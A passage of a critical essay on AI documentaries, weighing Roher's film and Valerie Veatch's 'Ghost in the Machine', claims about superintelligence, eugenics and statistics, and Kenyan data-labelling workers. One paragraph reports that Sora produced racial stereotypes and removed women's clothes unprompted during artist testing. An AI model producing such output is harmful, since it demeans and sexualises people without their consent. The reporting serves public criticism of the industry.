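Muldowney and Bender's complaints about particular claims are good. One speaker says AI can make images "from scratch", though the programs learned from huge numbers of other people's pictures. Another says AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe, and Roher doesn't challenge this. Muldowney and Bender also object that the film mixes up different technologies that companies sell as AI. This confusion is common, and Bui's own article describes generative AI, the kind that produces text and pictures, as AI that will reach superintelligence.

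They are less convincing when they treat highly capable AI as imaginary. AI agents can already do a day of a skilled programmer's work, so it is reasonable to make a film about what comes next. Salesmanship also can't explain all the fear. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, each run a company that might benefit from looking powerful. But Geoffrey Hinton signed it too, and he had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

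Bui reports that Roher was also making the film for parents who don't follow technology. A director who admits to being confused may be a good guide for them. MIRI, which is much more worried than Roher, calls the film "a great place to start". Roher put the three chief executives on camera, which none of the six earlier directors managed. He also included Bender and other critics of the industry, though Bender could tell what he had left out of her interview.

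She preferred Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, in which she also appears. Veatch had joined a group of artists testing OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and found that it produced racial stereotypes and removed women's clothes unprompted. She told anlen and Cizek in *The Synthesis* that the company didn't care when she reported this. She then recorded nearly forty Zoom interviews with historians, computer scientists and human rights activists, mostly at her own expense.

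Veatch traces the idea of measurable intelligence, and the statistics behind machine learning, to the eugenics movement, which aimed to breed supposedly better people. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed some of the basic methods of statistics, were indeed leading eugenicists. But the origin of a method doesn't determine whether it works, and doctors use Pearson's correlations to test medicines without sharing his politics. Veatch's claim that superintelligence is pseudoscience has to be supported with evidence about machines rather than the history of eugenics.

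Veatch says that films critical of technology struggle to find money because technology companies now own so much of film distribution. She also says that those that do get funding conclude that the "tech bros" should carry on, but that doesn't fit *iHuman* or Tyrell's distrust of the companies. Her claim about money is more plausible for her kind of criticism, because a film that warns of godlike AI still makes the product look powerful to investors, whereas hers makes it look worthless. The American public television series *Independent Lens* still acquired her film in March 2026.

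Veatch's most valuable addition is the Kenyan data workers, who sort and label the material that AI models learn from. The work can include reading descriptions of murder and child abuse for hours a day, so that a chatbot learns not to produce them. She says she hadn't known about these workers before she began the film. Their complaints about pay and trauma would be just as serious if AI fulfilled all of Kurzweil's hopes.
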